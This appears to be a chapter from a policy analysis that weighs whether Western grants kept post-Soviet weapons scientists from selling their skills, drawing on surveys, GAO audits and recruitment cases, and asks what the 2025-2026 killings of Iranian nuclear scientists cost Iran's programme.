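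The best-known evidence on this dispute is a survey of Russian scientists' intentions and an audit of IPP, the US Energy Department's programme. Neither counted how often scientists sold their skills, so both are only indirect evidence.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme to find out what its grants had achieved. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Ball, who worked at an American weapons laboratory that ran IPP projects, believed the survey was the first systematic comparison of participants with non-participants.

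The atomic energy ministry would not let Ball and Gerber into its institutes, so their survey left out the warhead designers at Sarov and Snezhinsk. The survey instead covered scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons, only some of whom had done weapons-related research.

About 21 percent of the scientists were willing to consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Among those with Western grants, 12 percent were willing, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Ball told an audience in Washington in December 2004 that "the programs work". In a memo about the survey for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, she and Gerber wrote that they had previously seen "no evidence that these programs are effective".

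The three percentages do not fit together if half the sample held grants. With 12 percent of grant holders and 25 percent of other scientists willing to go, the overall figure should be 18.5 percent, not 21. Rounding could raise it only to about 19. The published article, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005), gives the overall share as one-fifth, which could be either figure rounded. If 21 and 12 are right and half the sample held grants, then 30 percent of the scientists without grants were willing to go. If all three percentages are right, only about 31 percent of the sample held grants. The 12 and 25 may also be estimates adjusted for differences such as age, which need not average to the overall share. Grant holders were less willing to go on any of these readings, but the difference could be 13 or 18 percentage points.

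A difference that large is probably not due to chance alone. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on a 13-point gap is roughly 6 points either way. But the scientists came from only twenty institutes, and those at the same institute tend to be alike, which could widen the margin. If it doubled, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point to 25.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the grants at random. Scientists with good contacts in the West may have been better at winning Western grants and also less interested in moving to Tehran. Suppose 10 percent of scientists with such contacts would consider moving, compared with 27 percent of those without. If 88 percent of grant holders had contacts and only 12 percent of the others did, then 12 percent of grant holders and 25 percent of the others would consider moving, even if the grants had changed nobody's mind.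 One trait is unlikely to divide the two groups that sharply, so this kind of selection probably explains only part of the gap.

Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, so the result does not simply reflect a difference between people who can win grants and people who can't. The unsuccessful applicants would be an even better comparison group, because they also wanted Western money. But there were only about 70 of them, too few for a precise estimate, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied.

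Considering a move is also very different from selling weapons expertise. The scientists were asked about work in their own fields, which could have involved weapons but could just as easily have meant teaching physics in Damascus. Grant holders who knew who was paying for the survey had a reason to give the reassuring answer. A question about moving abroad misses anyone who would have helped a foreign programme from home, for example through the kind of training that worried Parrish and Robinson.

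Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less likely to say they would go. Weapons experience made no difference, so officials could not use it to identify the people most likely to leave. This result doesn't undermine the American policy of directing grants towards weapons scientists, because the danger from a sale depends on what the seller knows as well as on the seller's willingness. If two physicists are equally tempted and only one has designed a warhead, that one is the better person to pay.

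Most of the scientists favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and many expressed a strong sense of national duty. Sixty-one percent said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. The ISTC may have influenced these attitudes, but the answers also fit its early defenders' belief that most scientists had never wanted to sell their skills.

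### A better test on different grants

Ganguli got around the problem of selection by studying the emergency grants that George Soros's foundation gave to basic scientists in 1993. To qualify for $500, about a year's salary, a scientist needed at least three publications in recognised journals since 1988. A scientist with three papers narrowly missed out if the earliest appeared in 1987 rather than 1988. Scientists just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike in other ways, so a later difference between the two groups is likely to be due to the money.

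Many eligible scientists never got a grant, and being just above the cutoff raised the share who did by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore had to scale up the differences between the groups. From 1994 to 1997, scientists just above the cutoff published about 0.4 more papers each than those just below it. If the whole difference came from the 15 percent who got grants because they were above the cutoff, they gained an average of 0.4 divided by 0.15, or between two and three papers each. A more careful calculation gives a gain of 1.9 papers, compared with a base of 1.7 papers.

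The grants also kept people in science. Among scientists just below the cutoff, half were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by an estimated 40 percentage points. The effect was large outside Moscow but absent in Moscow, where scientists had other sources of income. The scaling magnifies any error, so the 40-point estimate is less certain than it looks, but Ganguli still found a significant effect on staying in science in the 2017 published version.

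The $500 grants had no significant effect on emigration across the whole sample, but in Moscow they appear to have reduced it by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the top applicants seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept the team leaders productive enough to attract a foreign employer.

Soros paid basic researchers, few of whom had built weapons, and he paid them once, with almost no checks on how they used the money. Ganguli identified emigrants by the foreign addresses on their papers, so she would have missed anyone who went to a secret weapons laboratory and stopped publishing. Her study is good evidence that small payments could keep Soviet scientists doing research when they had few other sources of money, but it can't show whether the payments stopped anyone from going to Iran.

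### Whom the Energy Department paid

Even if payment worked, it could only stop people who had weapons expertise from selling it. In its 2007 audit of IPP, GAO looked at who had received the money. It had usable payment records for 97 of the 207 projects it selected, covering 6,453 people.

Of those people, 3,472, or 54 percent, had claimed no weapons experience on the forms they filled in to get paid. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or roughly $2,900 each on average, compared with $5,000 for people who did claim experience. The share of the money that went to weapons scientists was therefore somewhat larger than the headcount suggests. But 58 of the 97 projects broke the department's own rule that at least 60 percent of a team should have relevant experience from before 1991. Officials at five of the laboratories thought the minimum was 50 percent, and one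 had never heard of a minimum.

Some of the teams had changed greatly since the department approved them. A project to look for useful compounds in Russian organisms began with a list of 27 people and eventually paid 152. Another project, to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the list the department had reviewed. In July 2007 GAO's auditors visited an institute that an American laboratory official had confidently described as a home for Soviet biological weapons scientists. The project leader told them that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the department cancelled the project that month.

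The audit also found that about $3.6 million went to 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes GAO visited said the money helped them recruit, hire and keep younger scientists. GAO objected that this could prolong the danger, because a programme meant to draw people away from weapons institutes was helping the institutes replace them.

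Laboratory officials disagreed about whether young scientists belonged in the programme. One at Argonne would have questioned including anyone born after the mid-1960s. Senior officials at Livermore wanted to include scientists of any age, because older colleagues could pass weapons expertise on to younger ones. Their reasoning is sound where weapons skill comes from working beside experienced people, but it also supports GAO's objection, because paying an institute to recruit young scientists then adds to the number of people who could sell weapons skills.

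GAO had picked the projects for their variety, size and claimed success, so the 54 percent does not describe IPP as a whole. The figure also depends on what people declared, and some may have concealed secret careers. The Energy Department maintained that a majority of participants did have weapons experience. That would be true of GAO's sample if about 250 of the 3,472 people who claimed none, or 7 percent, were hiding it. For the share with experience to reach 60 percent, about a quarter of them would have to be hiding it. But institutes that wanted grants also had a reason to exaggerate their staff's experience. The audit is fairly convincing evidence that the department did not know whom it was paying, but weaker evidence that most of them lacked weapons experience.

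### The jobs the department counted

The department also claimed to have moved scientists into permanent civilian work. By April 2007 it reported 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, a total that was off by ten because of an arithmetic error. The figures came from a yearly survey of American partner companies and foreign institutes, and nobody checked the answers. An official at one large company had estimated its number of jobs by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of the engineers in its Moscow office.

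GAO examined 48 of the 50 projects that the department considered commercial successes and could not confirm many of the jobs:

- The department reported 350 jobs making radioisotopes at the Institute for Nuclear Research, near Moscow. Officials there knew of no more than 160, most of them part time. They could not speak for other institutes that had once been involved, so some of the missing jobs may have existed elsewhere.
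- An American company claimed 250 jobs at two institutes. At one of them, production had not started and no scientist had moved to a commercial job.
- A project on thorium fuel for reactors accounted for 510 jobs. A separate Energy Department contract had paid for more than 400 of them, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still working on anything related.

Almost a third of the 2,790 jobs were part time, and people who held them could keep their posts at a weapons institute. The department pointed out that its rules allowed this. The income from part-time work may still reduce the temptation to sell skills, but most people would not call such a job a new career outside the weapons complex. The department had counted part-time and full-time jobs together in its total.

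### The department's reply and its 2008 review

The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations but called the report unbalanced because the auditors had relied on a sample chosen by judgement. The department said projects could not succeed without some younger scientists. GAO replied that the department had a "mistaken and naive impression" of the institutes' motives, and that the institutes included younger scientists as a long-term way to recruit staff. The department also said it had obtained further evidence for the 350 jobs, but did not give it to the auditors. It rejected the recommendation to reassess the whole programme, saying it had already done so. GAO answered that the earlier reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered several programmes together and were out of date.

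Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman defended IPP before a House committee in February 2008. In *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, Arnaudo reports that Bodman said scientists were paid only when they delivered a product. When the committee's chairman asked whether the money went to particular contracts or to an institute's overheads, Bodman did not know. The answer matters because money for overheads helps maintain everything an institute does, including any weapons work.

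The department reviewed the programme that year. By its own account, it went through every project payment since 1994, found at least one institute of possible concern and cancelled two projects there. It also decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010, but concluded that the programme as a whole still served American interests. GAO, which tracked the response to its recommendations, reported that the department's intelligence office began checking the names of all foreign participants. This improved on relying mainly on the scientists' own declarations and the laboratories' impressions.

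The department also changed how it measured success. Its budget request for 2010 dropped the targets for scientists engaged and jobs created. The only remaining measure was how much money other partners had contributed, as a percentage of the US government's contribution. This showed whether companies and foreign governments were sharing the cost, but not whether the programme had stopped scientists from selling their skills.

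### What the agencies wanted

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, studied four American programmes for weapons scientists. In *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011), an excerpt from her book on them, she argues that poor measures of this kind arose because the Defense, Energy and State departments each defined the task and measured success to suit their own needs. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 on discouraging the spread of Soviet weapons expertise, but in her view it failed to convert or redirect any significant part of the weapons complex.

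Weiner also blames an argument that Congress never settled. Supporters saw the programmes as part of American defence, while opponents saw them as charity for a former enemy that might free up money for Russian weapons. The argument resumed whenever the programmes needed new funds, and officials planned their work partly around the conditions that Congress might impose next. This may help explain the job figures, because officials can defend 2,790 jobs to a suspicious committee more easily than an unknown number of prevented sales.

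Other experts put more weight on small budgets, weak coordination in Washington and Russian obstruction. Money was not the main constraint for IPP, at least. In every year after 1998, the department carried over more unspent money than Congress gave it for the following year, and from 2003 to 2005 the balance was over twice the annual budget. Russian obstruction is harder to dismiss. The Russian government would not supply scientists' CVs, and its customs service held up a project on artificial legs for nearly a year, though only after the Americans had mislabelled a testing device.

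Weiner goes further and claims that the United States would have fallen behind in creating jobs even with full Russian cooperation, much more money and a united Congress. Nobody can test that claim, since it concerns something that didn't happen. The department's expansion of IPP to keep it relevant fits her account, but any agency, whatever its motives, would have found it difficult to create civilian jobs in towns built around a single weapons plant.

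Her verdict also concerns jobs and conversion. By that standard, a scientist who got a short research contract every year but never found a civilian job would count as a failure, even though he may no longer have had a reason to sell anything. Weiner lists this temporary income as one of two important successes, along with closer relations with Russia. In the early 1990s some weapons scientists had little or no income except from American funds, and she writes that the money saved some institutes from closing.

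### Why few known sales prove little

If few scientists sold their skills, at least three reasons are possible, and each can lead to the same number of known cases. The table uses invented figures to show how.

| Explanation | Sales if nobody had paid | Actual sales | Share discovered | Known sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmes worked | 50 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| The threat was small | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
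| Most sales stayed secret | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5 |

The last column alone isn't enough to tell which row is true. More than one row can be partly true, and the second covers several causes. Few governments may have been looking for specialists, scientists may have refused out of loyalty, or the Russian security services may have stopped them. In each case, the Western grants would have had little to prevent.

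The third row is a real possibility. According to Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated by the late 1990s, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. A consultant who advised a foreign programme by email would have been even harder to find.

Ball and Gerber's survey offers some support for the second row, which is awkward for the programmes' defenders. A quarter of the scientists without Western grants said they would consider working in one of the four countries. If the same was true of even 10,000 people with weapons expertise, 2,500 would have considered it, but few are known to have gone. Something other than a Western grant must have held back nearly all of them, such as family, conscience, the security services or the lack of an offer.

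Even in the worst years at the nuclear institutes, there was no known mass departure of people who knew how to design warheads. Weiner describes the suicide in October 1996 of Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of Russia's leading nuclear weapons laboratories. His staff had gone unpaid for five months, and their usual pay averaged about $30 a month. The ISTC had been making grants for more than two years by then. Those grants may still have reached the few people who mattered most, so the lack of a mass departure doesn't show that they were useless. But it also suggests that a missed salary was not enough, by itself, to make a typical weapons scientist sell their skills.

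By the mid-2000s, the case for the programmes was weaker. At 14 of the 22 institutes GAO visited in 2007, officials said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of anyone leaving for a country of concern. They worried more about losing people to the United States and Western Europe. A senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant. He had an interest in presenting Russia as recovered, but five of the 14 American companies GAO interviewed agreed with him. If payment prevented sales, it probably did so mostly in the 1990s.

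A small effect might still have been worth the price. In 2005 the ISTC paid its participants about $1,760 each. If Ball and Gerber's 13-point gap was entirely due to grants, paying 100 scientists for a year made 13 of them unwilling to consider a move, at about $13,500 each. If only 46 percent of those paid had weapons experience, as GAO's sample suggests, the cost per relevant scientist rises to about $29,000. Preventing an actual departure cost more, because most people who are willing to leave never do. If one in a hundred willing scientists would have left, preventing one departure cost about $3 million, which is cheap if that person could have helped to build a bomb. If one in ten thousand would have left, it cost about $300 million. The result depends almost entirely on the share who would have left, and neither the survey nor the audit shows what it was.

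### What evidence could tell the explanations apart

The donors could have run a randomized experiment. In March 2001, for example, the State Department funded only 31 of the 92 proposals that met its criteria. It could have drawn lots among the proposals it considered equally urgent, then tracked the scientists who were funded and those who were not. Officials would have hated leaving a dangerous institute's grant to chance, but they were already rejecting acceptable proposals, and they could have exempted the most alarming cases.

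Sales are too rare for such a trial to measure directly. Suppose one in 1,000 unpaid scientists would sell, and payment halves the risk. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each group alone would be larger than the 35,000 specialists the Energy Department considered at risk in 2006. Researchers would instead have to count events that are more common but still closer to a sale than a questionnaire answer is, such as approaches from foreign recruiters, unexplained trips or requests to train foreign students.

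The timing of sales could also help show whether the grants worked. If the threat was large and the grants contained it, investigators should find more sales from 1992 and 1993, before the ISTC had paid anyone, than from later years, allowing for the time a foreign buyer needs to make contact. Sales should also have risen after Russia withdrew from the centre and the money stopped. This second test is weaker, because by 2015 many of the specialists had retired and the rest had better salaries than in 1994.

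Comparing institutes would be useful for the same reason. The four military biological institutes that never applied to the ISTC had staff with dangerous skills and no Western grants. If their scientists sold their skills no more often than scientists at institutes with grants, the grants probably made little difference. But the secrecy that kept donors out would also make sales from those four institutes the hardest to discover.

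The most useful evidence would come from the foreign programmes that tried to hire Soviet specialists. Their files could show how many people recruiters approached, what they offered and why people refused. If recruiters made hundreds of offers and scientists with grants refused more often than those without, the grants deserve much of the credit for keeping scientists from selling their skills. If recruiters made only a handful of offers, the grants had little to prevent. And if the files named many specialists whom Western intelligence had never noticed, the small number of known sales would be misleading.

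## What moved when weapons scientists moved, died or retired

In 1992 North Korea tried to hire a large group of Russian missile engineers, more than a year before the ISTC paid its first scientist. This is the best-documented attempt to buy Soviet weapons skills, and it came when such deals should have been easiest to arrange. Other cases involve an explosives specialist who spent six years in Iran, biologists whom Iranian officials courted, and a Pakistani smuggling network that kept weapon designs as computer files. They give some idea of what a buyer gained by hiring a specialist or obtaining a document.

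Israeli and American attacks killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists in 2025 and 2026, so Iran also provides evidence about the loss of expertise. A programme that relies on a few experts should struggle after such losses, while one with large teams and good records should recover.

### The missile engineers from Miass

The recruiter, Anatoliy Rubtsov, started work in February 1992 in Miass, a city in the Urals where the Makeyev bureau designed missiles for Soviet submarines. In the Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Russian security official says that a man claiming to have Moscow's authority asked officials in Miass whether their staff would like to work in China or North Korea, and that the bureau, which was short of money, was interested. Rubtsov in fact worked for North Korea, according to *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*, a compilation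 of press reports by the American research centre CNS. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month.

Ten of the recruits visited North Korea in August to check that the jobs were real. On 15 October Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow, and by 5 November they had stopped 64 in all. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before sending them home. Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend relations. In January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

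The accounts differ on some details. A 2017 Washington Post investigation, republished by IOL, dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and puts the pay at $1,200 a month. That date must be wrong, because news agencies had described the arrests by February 1993. CNS also lists 36 nuclear physicists whom the authorities supposedly stopped at Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east. That report is doubtful because, as CNS adds, there were apparently no scheduled flights from there to North Korea.

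The North Koreans recruited from across the bureau's production line, from fuel specialists to nose cone designers, which suggests they did not think one brilliant engineer would be enough. About 60 people were ready to go, which weakens the idea that loyalty alone kept specialists at home. However, they may have believed Rubtsov's claim that the government approved. The police stopped them before the ISTC had made any grants, so the case can't show whether a grant would have persuaded them to stay.

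American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that a few engineers later reached North Korea and offered blueprints and advice. In June 2016 the country successfully tested a missile that closely resembles the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile from the Makeyev bureau. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, saw "solid evidence" that North Korea had acquired the R-27's blueprints. If the blueprints arrived in the 1990s, North Korea needed about two decades to build a working missile from them. Analysts told the Post that the country had lacked the materials, engineering expertise and machine tools, and acquired them slowly.

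It is less certain who supplied the drawings. In 1993 the Makeyev bureau was trying to sell its missiles as satellite launchers through a joint venture with American investors, but the venture never got the waiver it needed under arms-control rules. Elleman assumes that the bureau pitched the same ideas to others, including the North Koreans. If so, the bureau itself may have sold the designs, and a grant to an individual engineer would not have prevented that. Shuster (2018), in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, argues that North Korea could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. But a resemblance between missiles can show where a design came from without showing who passed it on.

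North Korea has since tried to get Russian files directly. The Japan Times (2023) reported that North Korean hackers were inside the networks of another Russian rocket bureau for at least five months of 2022, though nobody could establish whether they took any data.

### A specialist in Iran and Iranian students in Russia

Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet nuclear weapons specialist, lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* links him to Amad, Iran's secret nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. By its account, he trained an Iranian engineer, Saeed Borji, in explosives work around 2000. Borji later ran an explosives research centre for SPND, the defence organisation that succeeded Amad.

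Danilenko told the Russian press in 2011 that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme. His civilian speciality was using explosives to make tiny diamonds, and Borji published a paper on the subject with two colleagues in 2009. There is strong evidence that Danilenko worked in Iran, but the evidence of how much he taught his hosts about weapons is weaker, because it depends largely on intelligence reports and on the interpretation of Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018.

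If the Institute is right, one foreigner passed on a dangerous skill that remained in Iran after he left. But he had six years, and his students already worked for a programme with its own laboratories. He could fill a gap in their knowledge but not give them a weapon, and Amad ended without one. His diamond research also poses a problem for redirection, because a Western donor might well have funded such research as peaceful work.

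Iranians also went to Russia to study. At least three of the eleven senior nuclear scientists whom Israel named after killing them in June 2025 had Russian doctorates. Two of them finished in 1997 and 1998, when the ISTC was already paying thousands of Russian scientists. Their subjects were theoretical physics and nuclear engineering, and there is no sign that their professors taught them to design weapons. Still, grants to Russian scientists could do little to stop Iranians from studying in Russia. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security.

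The visits may have continued. Padovan reports in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* that scientists connected to SPND made at least two covert trips to Russian military research institutions in 2024. They were looking for technology that would help them check a weapon design without testing it. It is not known whether they got it.

### Iran's offers to biologists

Shalkovskyi's *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002) collects the known cases of chemical and biological weapons scientists who helped foreign governments. Shalkovskyi, a Ukrainian diplomat, wrote it as a master's thesis at an American naval college and relied mainly on newspapers and other published sources.

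His most detailed case comes from a New York Times investigation of December 1998. Iranian officials had offered Russian biologists as much as $5,000 a month. Most refused, but scientists told the reporters that at least five of their colleagues had gone to Iran. Visiting Iranian delegations spoke of scientific exchanges and were particularly interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. One Moscow institute officially turned them down, but its deputy director couldn't rule out that some employees had accepted, because the institute had lost 15 percent of its researchers in 1997 alone.

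The visits are well established. Schweitzer reports that the journalists found Iranian business cards at several former bioweapons institutes near Moscow, whose leaders acknowledged the visits but said they had no interest in helping. The reports of the five departures, however, come from colleagues.

It is even harder to tell what Iran gained. In 1995 the London Sunday Times claimed that Russian experts had given Iran's biological programme a "quantum leap forward", from basic research to production. Shalkovskyi also reproduces a Russian intelligence estimate for 1999, according to which Iran had only small-scale production and had done no testing. Russia had a reason to play down a leak from its own institutes, but if the programme had advanced that much by 1995, it should have been further along by 1999.

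In March 1992 a former director of the microbiology centre at Obolensk, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese and North Korean embassies in Moscow. Neither is known to have replied. Russian authorities learned of the offers only in 1996, so a sale could easily have stayed secret for years. The embassies' apparent lack of interest in one of the most senior people in the field also suggests that demand was lower than Western officials feared.

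Syria may have gained more through a 1992 agreement with the Russian government to create a centre for environmental protection that would also study defence against chemical weapons. Three of the Russian scientists there had reportedly worked on a new class of nerve agents. Israel's defence minister claimed in 1996 that Russians were helping Syria make a nerve agent, but Syria still depended on foreign chemicals and equipment. A grant meant to prevent illicit sales does little to stop scientists from taking foreign jobs that their own government approves.

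Shalkovskyi concludes that chemical and biological brain drain happened only "to a very limited degree", and that Iran and Syria were the only countries of concern that used Russian specialists. He partly credits American programmes because nobody had confirmed a large-scale movement. That is weak evidence that the programmes worked, since he also lists other obstacles, including the security service's power to stop people travelling and scientists' reluctance to uproot their families.

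His figures for emigration are shaky too. He infers that at least a few hundred chemical and biological weapons scientists left Russia, but he also cites an American official's estimate that about 3,000 left Biopreparat alone between 1992 and 1995. Tucker put the Biopreparat figure at about 300. On any of these figures, the known cases in Iran and Syria are a small fraction of those who emigrated. Little is known about what most of the others did abroad.

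### The plant in Kazakhstan and the Khan network's files

In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan to find out what knowledge and skills a biological weapon requires. She concluded that making one took tacit skills as well as money, recipes, equipment and buildings. Those skills are not readily available, and former weapons staff had built them up through experience.

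Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding makes brain drain a more serious danger than the loss of documents, because experience moves with people. But it doesn't show how much of that experience one person could take abroad. She thinks much of it belonged to teams, and the Kazakh staff who failed to reproduce another institute's anthrax weapon from its documents fit that theory. But they may have failed because they lacked one or two people who knew the process. A better test would be whether a visit from those people solved the problem. Danilenko's stay in Iran is the known case closest to such a test, and it suggests that some skills did move with a single person.

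The closest parallel to a copied model file is the work of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network also gave Libya documents describing a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials later told International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors that they had nobody competent to evaluate the documents. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a bomb.

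In 2008 the agency's head reported that the network had also held weapon designs in electronic form, which made them easier to pass on. Swiss authorities had destroyed one set of the network's files the year before, but later discovered that copies had survived in a prosecutor's archive. The designs resembled model weights in that nobody could be sure of having found every copy. But the designs did no work by themselves, and Libya still needed material, workshops and people who could understand them. North Korea likewise needed machine tools before it could use the Soviet missile drawings.

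### How many Iranian scientists died

Attacks on individual scientists in Iran began years before the wars of 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six people killed by Israel before June 2025. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, gives a total of ten since 2007. The totals probably differ because the two sources disagree about which deaths were assassinations and who was part of the nuclear programme.

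The same problem affects the figures for June 2025. Israel's armed forces named eleven senior nuclear scientists as killed. An Associated Press report in Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, put the number at 14 or more soon after the fighting. The Institute for Science and International Security reached 19 by adding names from Iranian media, but it found no evidence that the eight it added had worked for Amad or SPND. One was the wife of a man on Israel's list, and another was an AI specialist who may have died only because a building near his home exploded. *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) put the number of dead researchers at more than 30.

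There is no agreed count of the scientists killed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Salem and Shalev report in *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran’s nuclear expertise* that the first strikes killed the chairman of SPND and that a later one killed a head of research there. Another victim, Mohammad Reza Kia, was a younger scientist who had been a doctoral student until 2017. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included libraries, archives and the people who might replace the dead. *We’ll Go No More Enriching*, an essay by the defence analyst Dino Garner for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, puts the total for both wars at "dozens".

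The eleven names are more useful than the larger totals for judging how much expertise was lost, because the Institute has traced most of those people's careers. A death toll that includes a scientist's wife and a bystander measures human loss rather than lost weapons skill.

### What the programme lost

The Institute for Science and International Security judges that the killings deprived Iran's weapons programme of its most capable and experienced people. Nine of the eleven had worked on Amad, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. Their skills also overlapped. Six knew about explosives, for example, so Iran could have lost one or two and still had others to do the work, but Israel killed all six within days. This may explain why the Institute thinks Iran could manage the earlier, isolated losses but will find it much harder to recover from these.

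The eleven were 60 on average, and Amad had officially ended more than 20 years earlier. Many of them would have retired within a decade. When they were killed, Iran lost the last years of their careers and, perhaps more importantly, the chance to have them train successors properly.

Iranian officials dismissed the loss. One said that "hundreds of nuclear scientists can replace those who were martyred". The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven had been professors, said that the deaths had left a gap that others could fill, but that this would take time. His claim is easier to believe, because hundreds of Iranians may have suitable degrees, but far fewer can have helped to run a weapons programme.

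Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of nuclear expertise as one. The Cipher Brief argued that the strategic effect of the killings would be limited because Iran's knowledge is "archived, teachable, and distributed". Its examples include teams that make centrifuge parts and specialists who model enrichment systems. Enriching uranium takes a large workforce, and most of those people survived. The eleven people killed mattered mainly for their expertise in turning enriched uranium into a weapon, which far fewer people had ever worked on.

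Garner thinks hardly anyone is left in Iran who could do it. He writes that only a few people understood how the whole weapon fitted together, and that "those heads are gone". He took the first statement from the Institute but dropped its qualification that this was "likely". His numbers are also inconsistent. He reports that Israeli intelligence thought possibly fewer than 40 people had this knowledge, but later puts the number at "perhaps a dozen minds". The eleven deaths would be at most about a quarter of a group of 40, but nearly all of a group of a dozen. Israel reportedly kept a list of about 100 surviving scientists, which suggests it did not think the job was finished.

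The Iranian archive casts doubt on Garner's further claim that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead scientists' knowledge survives in writing. When Amad's leaders met in 2003 to shrink the programme and hide what remained, one insisted that they document all their past work. Another wanted the records gathered and good staff kept together. Israel's agents stole 110,000 documents from the archive in 2018, and its air force destroyed another copy in 2025, but other copies may exist. The leaders' wish to keep the staff as well as the records suggests that they did not expect either to be enough alone.

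Iran may find it hard to train replacements. Ten of the eleven had held university posts, and one of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had promoted university teaching that would provide recruits for secret work. After the June war, the government moved surviving scientists into safe houses, which protects them but also separates them from their students. Iran International cites an official who said that people with no connection to the nuclear programme had taken over their teaching.

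Padovan assesses the killings using a 1995 argument by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if a whole generation of designers failed to pass on its tacit skill. She doubts that Israel has achieved this, because Iran still has surviving scientists, students and possible help from Russia. She expects the killings to cause a delay of years.

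The wider history of such attacks supports this. The political scientists in Georgia Tech's article gathered nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists. They conclude that targeting scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and may make a government want the bomb more. But no earlier case involved so many senior people at once, so these cases are an imperfect guide to Iran.

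Official reports of recovery since then are hard to interpret. In Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), an official puts the damage at about $1.9 billion. In its *Shahid Beheshti University’s laser institute continues scientific work despite US-Israeli strike* (2026), university officials say that research there continues. Press TV is Iranian state media, and a working laser laboratory shows little about whether anyone still has the skills to build a weapon.

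Iran might also be able to build a bomb with less expertise than it had. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme, told Salem and Shalev that the country's uranium and accumulated knowledge would be enough for a simple bomb, perhaps within one or two years of a decision to build one. If she is right, the scientists' deaths reduced Iran's ability to build a compact warhead more than its ability to build a crude device.

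### Paying the survivors

In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, written in October for an American arms control group, Agahi (2026) argues that killing experts may slow a nuclear programme but does not erase what they taught others or dismantle the system that trained them. Her main example is the 2020 assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's weapons work. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring more uranium enrichment. This shows that the government became more determined, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could replace Fakhrizadeh, because enrichment did not depend on his particular skills.

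Agahi suggests that the Soviet redirection programmes are one possible answer to the problem of surviving expertise. Garner also wants to offer Iran's remaining scientists a way out, and he calls the post-Soviet model "a proven template". That is too strong, because there is little evidence that grants prevented sales. The ISTC also worked with the Russian government's consent, whereas Iran guards its scientists and wants to keep using them. In August 2025 it hanged one, Roozbeh Vadi, for allegedly giving information to Israel, so the contact with foreign colleagues that the ISTC's defenders valued could now get an Iranian scientist killed.

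Iran would resemble the Soviet case more closely if the Iranian state collapsed. In the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), Kelsey Davenport warns that Iranian scientists might then sell their expertise to other governments or armed groups. They could lose their salaries and guards at the same time, as many Soviet specialists did, and paying them would make more sense than it does while the government still employs them.

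### Persons, teams or documents

These cases suggest that most weapons expertise lay in teams and the industry around them. Documents were the easiest part to move but were of little use on their own. North Korea apparently needed two decades to use the Soviet drawings, and Libya never used the designs it bought. Chemical weapons may be a partial exception. The Aum Shinrikyo cult allegedly used a Russian military recipe for the nerve agent it released in Tokyo, though its members still had to make the agent themselves.

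Individuals mattered most when a programme already had staff and laboratories but could not solve a particular problem. Danilenko seems to have helped Iran with such a problem. A few senior people may also have understood how all the parts of a weapon fitted together, and the Institute thinks Iran has lost such people. Neither kind of person could have built a weapon alone, but gaining or losing one might have sped up or delayed a programme by years.

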